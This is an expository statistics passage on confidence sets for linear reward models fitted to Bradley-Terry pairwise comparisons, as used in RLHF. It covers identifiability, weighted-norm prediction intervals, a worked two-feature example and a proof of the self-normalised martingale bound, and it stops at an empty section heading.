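# Confidence sets for linear reward models learned from Bradley-Terry comparisons

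## Linear rewards, pairwise comparisons and confidence ellipsoids

People often find it easier to choose the better of two things than to score either one. Teachers compare pairs of essays, tasters compare pairs of wines, and annotators who help train language models pick the better of two answers to a prompt. A reward function models these choices by giving each option a score, called its reward, with higher-reward options winning more often. We can't observe the rewards directly, and people answer inconsistently, so many reward functions remain plausible after a finite number of comparisons. A confidence set is a collection of these plausible reward functions, constructed to contain the true one with a stated probability.

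The Bradley-Terry model is the usual link between rewards and choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Chess ratings use a version of it, as does most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train a language model to earn high rewards. If the reward is also linear in known features, the confidence set can be an ellipsoid, and a short formula then bounds the error in any predicted preference.

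### Rewards, features and answers

Each option a has a feature vector φ(a) of d numbers, which the learner knows. Its reward is θ*·φ(a), where the true parameter θ* is an unknown vector of d weights. For language models, an option is a prompt and a response, and φ(a) is typically the vector that a pretrained network computes just before its last layer. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The linear theory holds φ fixed and covers only the last layer, whereas developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, which also changes φ.

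Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a beats b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ(θ*·φ(a) − θ*·φ(b)) = σ(z·θ*), with z = φ(a) − φ(b).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a probability. The vector z is the feature difference, and z·θ* is the preference difference, or the logit of the preference probability. When the preference difference is 0, a and b are equally likely to win. When it is 1, a wins 73% of the time, and when it is 3, a wins 95% of the time. Swapping a and b changes the sign of both z and the answer, so the information in the comparison stays the same.

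Two limits fix the scale. The vector z has length at most 1, and θ* has length at most S, a bound that the learner knows, so no preference difference can exceed S in size. Some papers use different limits. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, limit each feature vector to length 1, so their feature differences can reach length 2. Halving z and doubling θ* converts their setting to this one without changing any probability, but their S becomes 2S.

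With z as the input and the answer as the output, this is logistic regression without an intercept. Much of the theory comes from logistic bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action x and receives a yes-or-no reward with success probability σ(x·θ*). The results about estimating θ* carry over when z replaces x. Das and colleagues point out that preference learning is not quite a logistic bandit, since the learner can only compare responses to the same prompt. This restriction limits which z's are available, but it does not change what an answer to a given z implies about θ*.

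We also assume that, given all earlier questions and answers and the current z, the next answer is 1 (the first option wins) with probability σ(z·θ*) and 0 otherwise. The learner may therefore use earlier answers to choose z, but it may not, for example, drop a comparison because its answer looked odd.

### Fitting the weights

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ that gives the observed answers the highest probability. Equivalently, it minimises the log-loss

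L(θ) = −Σ [ y log σ(z·θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ)) ],

where y is the answer and the sum runs over the comparisons made. The log-loss is convex, so standard solvers find its minimum if it has one.

The log-loss sometimes has no finite minimiser. Suppose a learner asks about one pair ten times and the first option wins every time. The loss is then 10 log(1 + e^(−z·θ)), which keeps falling as z·θ grows. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, add a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length of θ. The penalised loss is strictly convex and always has exactly one minimiser, the regularised estimate. Others minimise the plain log-loss over vectors of length at most S, including Das and colleagues; Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*; and Lee, Yun and Jun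 (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*.

The choice has consequences for the proofs. The gradient of the penalised loss is

Σ (σ(z·θ) − y) z + λθ,

and it equals zero at the regularised estimate θ̂. That equation ties the estimation error to the noise in the answers, and several confidence ellipsoids start from it. But a regularised estimate can be longer than S, which puts it outside the set of parameters that the learner considers possible. A norm-constrained estimate stays inside, but it can land on the boundary, where the gradient need not vanish, and a proof then needs some other starting point.

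### One number, three roles

The slope of the sigmoid is σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). An answer that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). The answer to z is 1 with probability σ(z·θ*), so its variance is σ′(z·θ*).

The same number reappears in the curvature of the loss. Differentiating the gradient once more gives the curvature matrix

H(θ) = Σ σ′(z·θ) z zᵀ + λI,

where z zᵀ is the d-by-d matrix of products of the entries of z, and I is the identity matrix. The answers y have dropped out: they shift the position of the minimum, while the questions and θ alone determine the curvature. Each comparison adds curvature in the direction of its own z, in proportion to the slope at its own logit.

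Comparisons between evenly matched options get the most weight, even though their answers are the noisiest. A small change Δ in the logit moves the winning probability by σ′Δ, while the standard deviation of the answer is √σ′. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √σ′ Δ, which is largest where the slope σ′ is largest. The slope peaks at 0.25 for an even match and falls to about 0.105 at a logit of 2 and 0.045 at a logit of 3, so a comparison that one side wins 95% of the time counts for less than a fifth of an even one. When one option nearly always wins, the answers barely help distinguish a logit of 4 from a logit of 6.

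The design matrix V is the unweighted sum of z zᵀ over the comparisons, plus a multiple of the identity. A learner can compute V from the questions alone, whereas H(θ) also requires a parameter at which to evaluate the slopes. When logits stay between −S and S, every slope lies between 1/κ and 1/4, where κ = 2 + e^S + e^(−S). For S = 1 the range is 0.197 to 0.25, so H and V are nearly proportional. For S = 5 the lower end drops to 0.007, and a method that assigns every comparison the minimum slope loses most of the information in the close ones. Faury and colleagues, like Das and colleagues, give V the regulariser κλI, so V/κ never exceeds H(θ) in any direction.

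### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. They also can't determine any part of the reward that cancels in every feature difference z. In language models, this includes every feature that depends on the prompt alone, such as its length or topic. Two responses to the same prompt have the same value for such a feature, so its weight can't be learned from within-prompt comparisons, however many there are. This is harmless if the reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt, but it is a problem when comparing rewards across prompts.

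The scale of the reward, by contrast, is identifiable, but only because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise in advance. Doubling the length of the weight vector therefore describes a person who answers more consistently. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) replaces the fixed noise with a learned variance, and preference data then no longer determine the joint scale of the reward and its spread.

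The constant is easiest to see in ranking problems without features. There, each of K options has its own weight, and φ(a) has a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. Every z then has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so adding the same number to every weight leaves z·θ unchanged. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, which picks one parameter from each set of equivalent ones. They note that this suffices when the comparisons form a connected graph, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two options.

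They impose the sum-to-zero condition for general features as well, and so do Das and colleagues, who say it ensures that θ* is identifiable. For general features, it does not always ensure this. If the z's span the whole space, θ* is already identifiable, and the condition excludes reward functions that could have been true. If every z is a multiple of (1, 1), the comparisons leave θ* undetermined along (1, −1), and the condition doesn't help because the entries of (1, −1) sum to zero. A learner needs z's that span every direction that matters. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls a span of the full space the usual full-rank condition for a linear Bradley-Terry reward. With 4,096 features, meeting this condition takes at least 4,096 comparisons, and meeting it does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

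A direction missing from the questions asked so far is harmless for predicting preferences if it cancels in every possible question, but otherwise it can be a serious problem because a future question may depend on it. Das and colleagues construct a case with N prompts, each with two responses. For all but one of the prompts, z = (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameter is α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt. A learner who samples T prompts at random, with T much smaller than N, will probably miss the unusual one. If all T answers also favour the first response, the norm-constrained estimate is (α, 0). This estimate correctly favours the first response on the common prompts but predicts −α/2 for the unusual one, which is the wrong sign.

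The proof sets α = 2 log(N − 1) to make this outcome likely. With 1,000 prompts and 50 comparisons, it happens at least 90% of the time. The value of α is then 13.8, and people pick the better response 99.9% of the time, which is more consistent than real annotators are. The failure can also occur with noisier answers. A regularised estimate puts zero weight on any direction without data, so it still predicts the wrong sign for the unusual prompt whenever it gets the common ones right. The estimate alone doesn't show that this prediction is unreliable, which is a good reason to want a confidence set beside it.

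### Confidence sets, confidence sequences and credible sets

A confidence set C is a set that the learner computes from the data and that satisfies

P(θ* ∈ C) ≥ 1 − δ

for every θ* that the assumptions allow. The number δ is the failure probability, often 0.05. In this statement θ* is fixed and C is random, since different answers would have produced a different set.

A confidence level describes how often the procedure produces a set containing the true parameter, not the probability that a particular set contains it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difference in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* with a deliberately absurd procedure. Draw two observations from a continuous population, and report the whole real line as the interval for the mean if the first is larger, or the empty set if it is not. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure because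 it covers the mean exactly half the time, but anyone who sees the output knows whether it contains the mean. Misreading the confidence level as the probability for a particular interval is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found this error in every population that researchers had tested, including people with long experience and substantial education. The example also shows that coverage alone does not make a confidence set useful. The set must also be small and shrink in the directions where data arrive.

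The definition above concerns a sample size that the learner fixed in advance. Someone who collects comparisons one at a time will want to look at the set after each answer and stop once it settles the question, and repeated looks at a fixed-sample set give it repeated chances to fail. A confidence sequence is a series of sets C₁, C₂, … that all contain θ* at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

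P(θ* ∈ C_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace confidence sequences back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. They prove that time-uniform coverage is equivalent to coverage at the time the experimenter stops, under any stopping rule. This guarantee requires wider intervals, but for estimating a single mean, one of their constructions stays within a factor of two of the ordinary large-sample interval's width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

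Active learning needs a guarantee that lets the learner both stop at any time and choose questions based on earlier answers. These are separate requirements. If the learner uses earlier answers to pick the next z, the z's depend on the noise, so a proof that treats them as fixed no longer applies, even when the sample size is set in advance. Martingale arguments, which follow the noise one answer at a time, can meet both requirements. For example, the guarantee of Lee and colleagues holds at every round and lets each question depend on the past.

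To construct a Bayesian credible set, the analyst chooses a prior distribution over θ, updates it with the answers, and reports a set that holds 1 − δ of the posterior probability. Anyone who accepts the prior can then say that θ* lies in this particular set with probability 1 − δ. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that this approach treats the data and the set as fixed and the parameter as random. It also notes that credible intervals do not in general have frequentist coverage and typically achieve it only in the limit of large samples.

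Bayesian methods for comparison data are well developed. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) use them to rank student work, sampling from the posterior to get credible intervals for each item's strength. They also prove that the posterior converges on the true strengths under adaptive pair selection, as long as the learner sometimes picks pairs at random. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for the first hundred comparisons.

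A Bayesian credible ellipsoid and a confidence ellipsoid can share a centre and an orientation and differ only in size. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* approximates the posterior of a logistic preference model with a Gaussian. With a standard normal prior, the Gaussian's inverse covariance is the identity plus the sum of the outer products, each weighted by p(1 − p), which is H(θ̂) with λ = 1. In two dimensions, this approximation gives a 95% credible ellipsoid a radius of 2.45 in the norm of H(θ̂). The radius of a confidence ellipsoid has to come from a theorem and is usually larger.

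### The ellipsoid and the error of a prediction

For a positive definite matrix A, the weighted norm of a vector x is

‖x‖_A = √(xᵀAx).

The norm ‖x‖_A = √(xᵀAx) is ordinary length when A = I. When A = V, a step x is long if many comparisons measured its direction, because xᵀVx is the sum of (z·x)² over the comparisons plus the regulariser's contribution. Zhu and colleagues divide their sum by the number of comparisons n, so their norms and reported radii are smaller by a factor of √n when the regularisers match.

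A confidence ellipsoid with radius β consists of all θ that satisfy ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of V, and the half-length of each axis is β divided by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. The ellipsoid is therefore narrower in directions that the learner's comparisons have covered more. Self-normalised martingale bounds give a β large enough for the ellipsoid to contain θ* with high probability. Changing β rescales the ellipsoid but doesn't change its shape or orientation.

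Usually nobody cares about θ* for its own sake. The quantity of interest is a preference difference z·θ*, perhaps for a pair that no one has compared. Over the ellipsoid, the largest possible error in it is exactly

max |z·(θ − θ̂)| = β ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}.

The proof has two halves. Write u = θ − θ̂, and let V^(1/2) be the symmetric square root of V. Then

z·u = (V^(−1/2) z)·(V^(1/2) u) ≤ ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} ‖u‖_V ≤ β ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}.

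The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which bounds a dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the second follows from the definition of the ellipsoid. Replacing u with −u gives the same bound on the negative side, so the formula limits the absolute error.

To see that it can be that large, take

u = β V⁻¹z / ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}.

The squared V-norm of u is β² (zᵀV⁻¹ V V⁻¹z) / ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹} = β², so θ̂ + u lies on the surface of the ellipsoid. Also, z·u = β zᵀV⁻¹z / ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} = β ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}, which is the upper bound. The argument doesn't depend on the particular form of V, so it also holds for an ellipsoid built from H(θ̂). Das and colleagues use the first half of the argument to bound the loss from acting on an estimated reward. Lee and colleagues use the full identity to replace a search over the ellipsoid with a formula.

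The formula is exact, so if an interval is too wide, the cause is β or the choice of ellipsoid. If the learner also knows that θ* has length at most S, it can discard any parts of the ellipsoid that may lie beyond that limit. Zhu and colleagues define their confidence set as the part within the limit, but write the worst case over it as if it were the whole ellipsoid. The formula is still a valid bound for the smaller set, but it is exact only if the extreme point satisfies the length limit.

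If θ* is in the ellipsoid, the bound also holds for all z at the same time, so there is no need to divide δ among the possible pairs, however many there are. But β must be large enough to cover errors in all d directions.

Directions with fewer comparisons have a larger norm under V⁻¹. In the example of Das and colleagues, 50 comparisons along (1, 0) plus the identity give V = diag(51, 1). The common question then has norm 0.14 under V⁻¹ and the unusual one has norm 0.87. The point estimates don't show this difference in uncertainty, but the confidence interval for the unusual question is about six times as wide.

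The same norm shows why one should estimate differences in reward rather than absolute rewards. Zhu and colleagues consider two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every z is (0, 1) or its negative, so the averaged matrix has a 1 in the second diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. With a regulariser of 0.01, the difference between the options has norm just under 1. The feature vector (1, 1) has norm about 10, which grows without limit as the regulariser shrinks, because the first weight never affects a comparison.

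### From a logit interval to a probability interval

Let w = β‖z‖_{V⁻¹}. On the event that the ellipsoid contains θ*, the preference difference lies between z·θ̂ − w and z·θ̂ + w. The sigmoid is increasing, so the preference probability lies between

σ(z·θ̂ − w) and σ(z·θ̂ + w).

Converting a logit interval to a probability interval with the sigmoid preserves coverage but changes the width a lot. A logit of 0 ± 1 becomes a probability between 0.27 and 0.73, while a logit of 4 ± 1 becomes one between 0.953 and 0.993. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a logit interval of ± w becomes a probability interval no wider than w/2. Which scale to use depends on the purpose. Faury and colleagues measure error after the sigmoid because a bandit's payoff is the probability of success. Das and colleagues measure it before the sigmoid because their goal is a high reward, and a large reward gap matters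 even where the winning probability has flattened out.

The interval determines the sign of the preference when |z·θ̂| > w. Its ends then lie on the same side of zero, the corresponding probabilities lie on the same side of 1/2, and the predicted winner is the true one if the ellipsoid contains θ*. In that case the estimate is off by at most w, so a true gap of |z·θ*| > 2w guarantees that the interval excludes zero. If the gap is smaller, the interval may still exclude zero, depending on the randomness in the comparisons. If two options have equal rewards, the interval can exclude zero only if the ellipsoid doesn't contain θ*, however much data is collected.

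### An example with two features

In an example with two features and S = 1, 90 of 100 comparisons have z = (1, 0), and the first option wins 56 of them. The other 10 have z = (0, 1), and the first option wins 6. Each group's log-loss depends on only one weight, so each estimated weight is the logit of the first option's winning frequency in that group: log(56/34) = 0.50 and log(6/4) = 0.41. The estimate has length 0.64, which is less than S, so the norm constraint does not bind.

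With the identity as regulariser, V = diag(91, 11). Its inverse has 1/91 and 1/11 on the diagonal, so the norms of the two axes under V⁻¹ are 1/√91 ≈ 0.105 and 1/√11 ≈ 0.302. For the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, which also has length 1, the norm is √((1/91 + 1/11)/2) ≈ 0.226. Setting β = 2 gives these intervals:

| Feature difference z | Times compared | Norm under V⁻¹ | Preference difference | Probability that the first option wins |
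|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 90 | 0.105 | 0.50 ± 0.21 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 0.302 | 0.41 ± 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.73 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.07 ± 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.63 |

The first axis has nine times as many comparisons as the second and is estimated a little under three times as precisely, since precision grows roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. More surprisingly, the interval in the third row excludes zero even though nobody compared that pair, while the interval in the second row still includes zero after ten comparisons. The third-row pair is diagonal, so the precise estimate along the first axis helps narrow its interval, and both estimated weights push its preference difference in the same direction. In the last row the weights push in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so an interval of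 the same width includes zero.

The proof also identifies the parameter in the ellipsoid that gives the largest error along the diagonal. It differs from θ̂ by (0.07, 0.57), so the second axis contributes 89% of the error. More comparisons along the first axis would hardly reduce this error, and active learning uses this kind of observation to choose which questions to ask.

The value β = 2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is too small for reliable coverage. Without any regulariser, the curvature of the log-loss is about 21.2 on the first axis and 2.4 on the second, which gives standard errors of 0.22 and 0.65. The half-widths in the table are slightly smaller than these. Under the usual normal approximation, an ellipsoid with β = 2 would contain θ* only about 36% of the time, and 95% coverage would take a radius of about 5.2. At that radius the interval for the first pair is 0.50 ± 0.55,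 and none of the four signs is determined. An ordinary 95% interval for the first pair alone, 0.50 ± 0.43, does exclude zero. The half-width grows from 0.43 to 0.55 because the ellipsoid has to cover every pair at once in two dimensions, and allowing for adaptive questions or repeated looks at the data would widen it further.

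## The self-normalised bound for martingales

The ordinary 95% interval for the first pair, 0.50 ± 0.43, is valid only if someone fixed both the questions and their number before seeing any answers. Active learning usually breaks both conditions. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proved a bound that requires neither, and many confidence ellipsoids for adaptively collected data are based on it.

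### How textbook intervals fail

Suppose two options have equal rewards. An experimenter compares them repeatedly, computes a textbook 95% interval after every answer, and stops when an interval first excludes an even match. At any one round, the interval is wrong about 5% of the time. But with normally distributed noise, the chance that the experimenter wrongly finds a difference is about 37% within 100 observations and over 50% within 1,000.

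If an experimenter tests for a preference after every comparison, using a threshold that is a fixed multiple of √n, the probability of finding one where none exists rises towards 100% as the comparisons continue. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum of n independent noise terms with standard deviation s keeps returning to values near s√(2n log log n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

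Choosing questions adaptively can bias the observed win rate even when the total number of questions is fixed. Suppose an experimenter can ask two questions and starts by comparing options a and b, again with equal rewards. If a wins, they ask about the same pair again. If a loses, they use the second question on a different pair. Half the time a's record is 0 wins out of 1, a quarter of the time it is 1 out of 2, and a quarter of the time it is 2 out of 2. The average win rate is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%, because a first win is averaged with a second answer and a first loss is not. The weight on each pair is random and depends on the noise in the answers.

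Larger samples don't necessarily fix this. Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, simulated a learner choosing between two options that both paid 0.3 on average, with normal noise. The learner chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the option that looked better so far. Across 5,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each, the standardised errors of the least-squares estimate were far from normally distributed, and the share of rounds that went to one option clustered around two values instead of one.

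That clustering explains the failure. The usual proof of normality, which Khamaru and colleagues take from Lai and Wei, requires the design matrix to approach a non-random matrix as data accumulate. When two options are tied, chance early results determine which one the learner favours, so the design matrix stays random however long the experiment runs.

### The noise still averages to zero

One thing in the two-question example remains unbiased. Define the noise in an answer as

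η = y − σ(z·θ*),

the answer minus its expected value. With equal rewards η is +1/2 or −1/2. The total noise in the comparisons of a and b is −1/2 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which averages to exactly zero. The bias only enters on dividing by the number of comparisons. A proof can therefore control the sum first and deal with the random weights afterwards.

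A filtration is the growing record of what the learner knows, here all past questions and answers plus the current question. Noise terms are martingale differences if each has mean zero given the record just before it arrives. Bradley-Terry noise meets this condition because σ(z·θ*) is the mean of the answer once z is known. The running sum of such terms is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given the record, is its current value. For a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the current one, as with a gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game.

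The noise must also have light tails. It is sub-Gaussian with parameter R if

E[exp(γη) | past] ≤ exp(γ²R²/2) for every number γ.

A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation R satisfies this with equality. The noise in a comparison takes two values that differ by 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives R = 1/2 for any winning probability. This is the noise's true standard deviation when the match is even, but it is too large when one side wins 95% of the time, since the standard deviation is then 0.22. Bernstein-type bounds partly correct for this by using the actual variance.

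### The theorem

Let

S_t = Σ η_i z_i and V_t = V₀ + Σ z_i z_iᵀ,

where the sums run over the first t comparisons and V₀ is a positive definite matrix fixed in advance, typically λI. The vector S_t is, up to sign, the gradient of the unpenalised log-loss at θ*. If the answers had no noise, S_t would be zero, so its size limits how far noise can push the estimate away from the truth.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

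‖S_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ 2R² log( det(V_t)^(1/2) det(V₀)^(−1/2) / δ ) for all t ≥ 0 at once.

The bound is self-normalised because S_t and the norm that measures it both depend on the same questions. S_t accumulates more noise in directions the learner has asked about often, and V_t⁻¹ gives those directions less weight. The right-hand side depends only on the questions, R and δ, so the learner can compute it at any time without knowing θ*.

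In Corollary 1 of the preprint, which is the version for all t, the exponent of det(V₀) is misprinted as +1/2. The correct exponent is −1/2, as in the theorem just before the corollary and the proof after it. The two versions agree when V₀ = I. With ten features, V₀ = 0.1·I and R = 1/2, the misprinted bound on the squared norm is too small by 11.5, which is more than enough for the confidence set to lose its stated coverage.

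### The proof

Fix a vector u before the experiment and follow the quantity

M_t(u) = exp( u·S_t − (R²/2) Σ (z_i·u)² ).

M_t(u) starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by exp(η z·u − R²(z·u)²/2). The learner chooses z before the answer arrives, so z·u is already fixed. Setting γ = z·u in the sub-Gaussian condition shows that the multiplier has mean at most 1. Hence M_t(u) is a supermartingale with mean at most 1. The learner may choose z by any rule that doesn't use the upcoming answer.

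We can think of M_t(u) as the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the noise will lean in the direction u. The game is fair at best, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich. S_t is therefore unlikely to have a large component in the direction u, because that would make the gambler rich.

The best u depends on the direction of S_t, which isn't known in advance, and a bet chosen after seeing the noise isn't a fair game. As *Self-normalized processes* (de la Peña, Klass and Lai, 2004) explains, if one could maximise over u inside the expectation, the normalised sum would have the same tail bound as a normal variable. One can't do this, but one can average over u with weights fixed in advance, which is called the method of mixtures.

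The gambler splits the dollar over all directions u at the start. Most of the bets lose, but some of the money is always near whichever u turns out best. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance V₀⁻¹/R² for the split. A fixed-weight average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, so the total fortune, M̄_t, also has mean at most 1.

The normal distribution makes the average computable. Its density is proportional to exp(−R² uᵀV₀u/2), which merges with the sum in M_t(u) to turn Σ z_i z_iᵀ into V_t. Completing the square then gives

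u·S_t − (R²/2) uᵀV_t u = ‖S_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}/(2R²) − (R²/2) ‖u − V_t⁻¹S_t/R²‖²_{V_t}.

The first term on the right doesn't involve u. The second is the exponent of another normal density, whose integral is proportional to det(V_t)^(−1/2). The density of the original bets contributes det(V₀)^(1/2), and the remaining constants cancel. The result is

M̄_t = (det V₀ / det V_t)^(1/2) exp( ‖S_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} / (2R²) ).

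The exponential is nearly what a gambler would have earned by knowing the best u in advance, and the determinant ratio accounts for the loss from not knowing it. This loss grows as data accumulate, because the bets that do well lie in a narrowing range around the best u, and a smaller share of the original dollar was placed in that range.

For a single fixed t, M̄_t is nonnegative with mean at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it is at least 1/δ with probability at most δ. Therefore M̄_t < 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

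To show that the bound holds at every round simultaneously, let τ be the first round at which it fails, or infinity if it never fails. Whether τ has arrived depends only on events so far, so τ is a stopping time. It also depends on the unknown θ*, but the proof doesn't need its value. The process that follows M̄ until round τ and stays constant afterwards is a stopped supermartingale, so its mean is still at most 1 at every round t. If the bound has failed by round t, this stopped process exceeds 1/δ, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most δ. Letting t go to infinity shows that the probability that the bound ever fails is also at most δ.

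Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace this construction to Freedman (1975). By Ville's inequality (1939), a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The guarantee therefore holds even for an experimenter who stops at the first significant result. The proof stops the process at the first failure, if there is one, and shows that this happens with probability at most δ.

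### How fast the bound grows

Adding a comparison z to the design matrix multiplies its determinant by 1 + ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹}, where V is the matrix before the addition. A question in a new direction therefore raises the bound more than a repeat of an old one. (The same identity later limits the total width of the intervals that an active learner meets.)

For a worst case, note that each z has length at most 1, so each comparison raises the trace of V by at most 1. With V₀ = λI the trace after t comparisons is at most dλ + t. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and the determinant is their product, and for a given sum the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. So

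log( det V_t / det V₀ ) ≤ d log(1 + t/(dλ)),

and the theorem becomes

‖S_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ R √( d log(1 + t/(dλ)) + 2 log(1/δ) ).

For ten features, λ = 1, R = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.6 after 1,000 comparisons and 4.3 after 10,000. Ten times as much data raises it by a fifth, but ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} falls by a factor of about three in directions that the learner keeps sampling, so the intervals in those directions still shrink. Lowering δ also has a small effect. At 1,000 comparisons, cutting it from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the right-hand side from 3.6 to 3.9.

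Computing the actual determinant can give a tighter bound than assuming the worst case. If 100 comparisons with ten features all have the same z of length 1, the log-determinant term is log 101 ≈ 4.6. If they are instead spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, it is 10 log 11 ≈ 24.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a shorter worst-case formula that replaces 2 log(1/δ) with d log(1/δ). This is looser than necessary when d > 2 and smaller than the theorem supports when d = 1, so the full expression is safer.

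### One pair, 100 comparisons

With a single feature, z = 1 in every comparison, V₀ = 1, R = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the design matrix after 100 comparisons is the number 101. The theorem gives

|S| ≤ (1/2) √( 101 (log 101 + 2 log 20) ) ≈ 16.4.

Hoeffding's inequality, which applies at one round fixed in advance, gives √(50 log 40) ≈ 13.6, and the normal approximation for a fixed sample gives 9.8. If the options are evenly matched, the first option would need at least 67 wins out of 100 to cross the self-normalised bound, 64 to cross Hoeffding's, and 60 to cross the normal approximation's.

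The natural way to extend Hoeffding's inequality to many rounds is to divide δ among them. The table compares the resulting bounds on |S|, with the normal approximation computed for an even match.

| Comparisons n | Normal approximation, round n only | Hoeffding, round n only | Hoeffding, δ divided over rounds 1 to n | Self-normalised, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
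| 100 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 42.9 | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 136 | 254 | 195 |

The self-normalised bound is narrower than the divided Hoeffding bound throughout, although it also covers every round after n. At 100 comparisons, it is about 20% wider than the Hoeffding bound for a single round. It needs 150 comparisons to bound the average noise as tightly as the single-round bound does with 100.

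In return, the experimenter can stop early. Suppose the first option's true win rate is 80%. Its wins then exceed half the number of comparisons by 0.3 per comparison on average, and this excess passes the boundary after about 27 comparisons. An experimenter who planned 100 comparisons can often stop before running half of them, or continue past 100 if the result is still unclear, without affecting the guarantee.

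At 100 comparisons the best V₀ is about 12, which lowers the bound from 16.4 at V₀ = 1 to 15.2. A larger V₀ concentrates the initial bets closer to u = 0, which suits longer experiments, but the analyst has to choose V₀ before seeing the answers. When V₀ is also the regulariser of the estimate, raising it pulls the estimate further towards zero, so the interval can get worse even if the noise bound improves.

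### From Brownian motion to ellipsoids

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe their proof as new and simpler, but they built it from older tools and note that a less general version of the bound had already appeared. Self-normalisation goes back to Student's t-statistic of 1908, which divides a sample mean by a standard error from the same sample. Robbins and Siegmund introduced the method of mixtures in 1970 to find the probability that Brownian motion ever crosses a curved boundary. In their survey *Pseudo-maximization and self-normalized processes* (2007), de la Peña, Klass and Lai call the method pseudo-maximization because it averages over u in place of taking the maximum over u, which cannot be used directly. They explain that the weights should be as even as possible, so that some always fall near the best u, but must taper off because their total has to be finite.

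The 2004 paper by the same three authors contains the one-dimensional result almost in full. They start from any pair of random variables A and B for which exp(uA − u²B²/2) has mean at most 1 for every u. Here A is S/R and B² is the sum of the squared z's. Averaging over a normal u, they show that, for x ≥ √2 and any y > 0,

|A| < x √( (B² + y)(1 + ½ log(1 + B²/y)) )

with probability at least 1 − exp(−x²/2). In the example with 100 comparisons this gives 22.4 instead of 16.4, because x² multiplies the logarithm where the later theorem merely adds it. But an intermediate line of their 2004 proof has the two terms added, and that line is the 2011 bound for one feature at one fixed time. What Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues contributed was a short, self-contained proof for vectors, a version that holds at all rounds at once, and confidence sets for least squares that people could use directly.

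The practical improvement was large all the same. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare their result with one they extract from Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2010), which bounds ‖S_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} at a fixed round by

2cR √(log t) √(d log t + log(1/δ)), with c = 3 + 2 log((1 + trace V₀)/λ₀),

where λ₀ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of V₀. The extra factor √(log t) makes it grow faster, and the constant is worse still. With one feature and 100 comparisons it limits |S| to about 261, even though |S| can't exceed 100 when each noise term is smaller than 1.

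### Tighter sets from better mixtures

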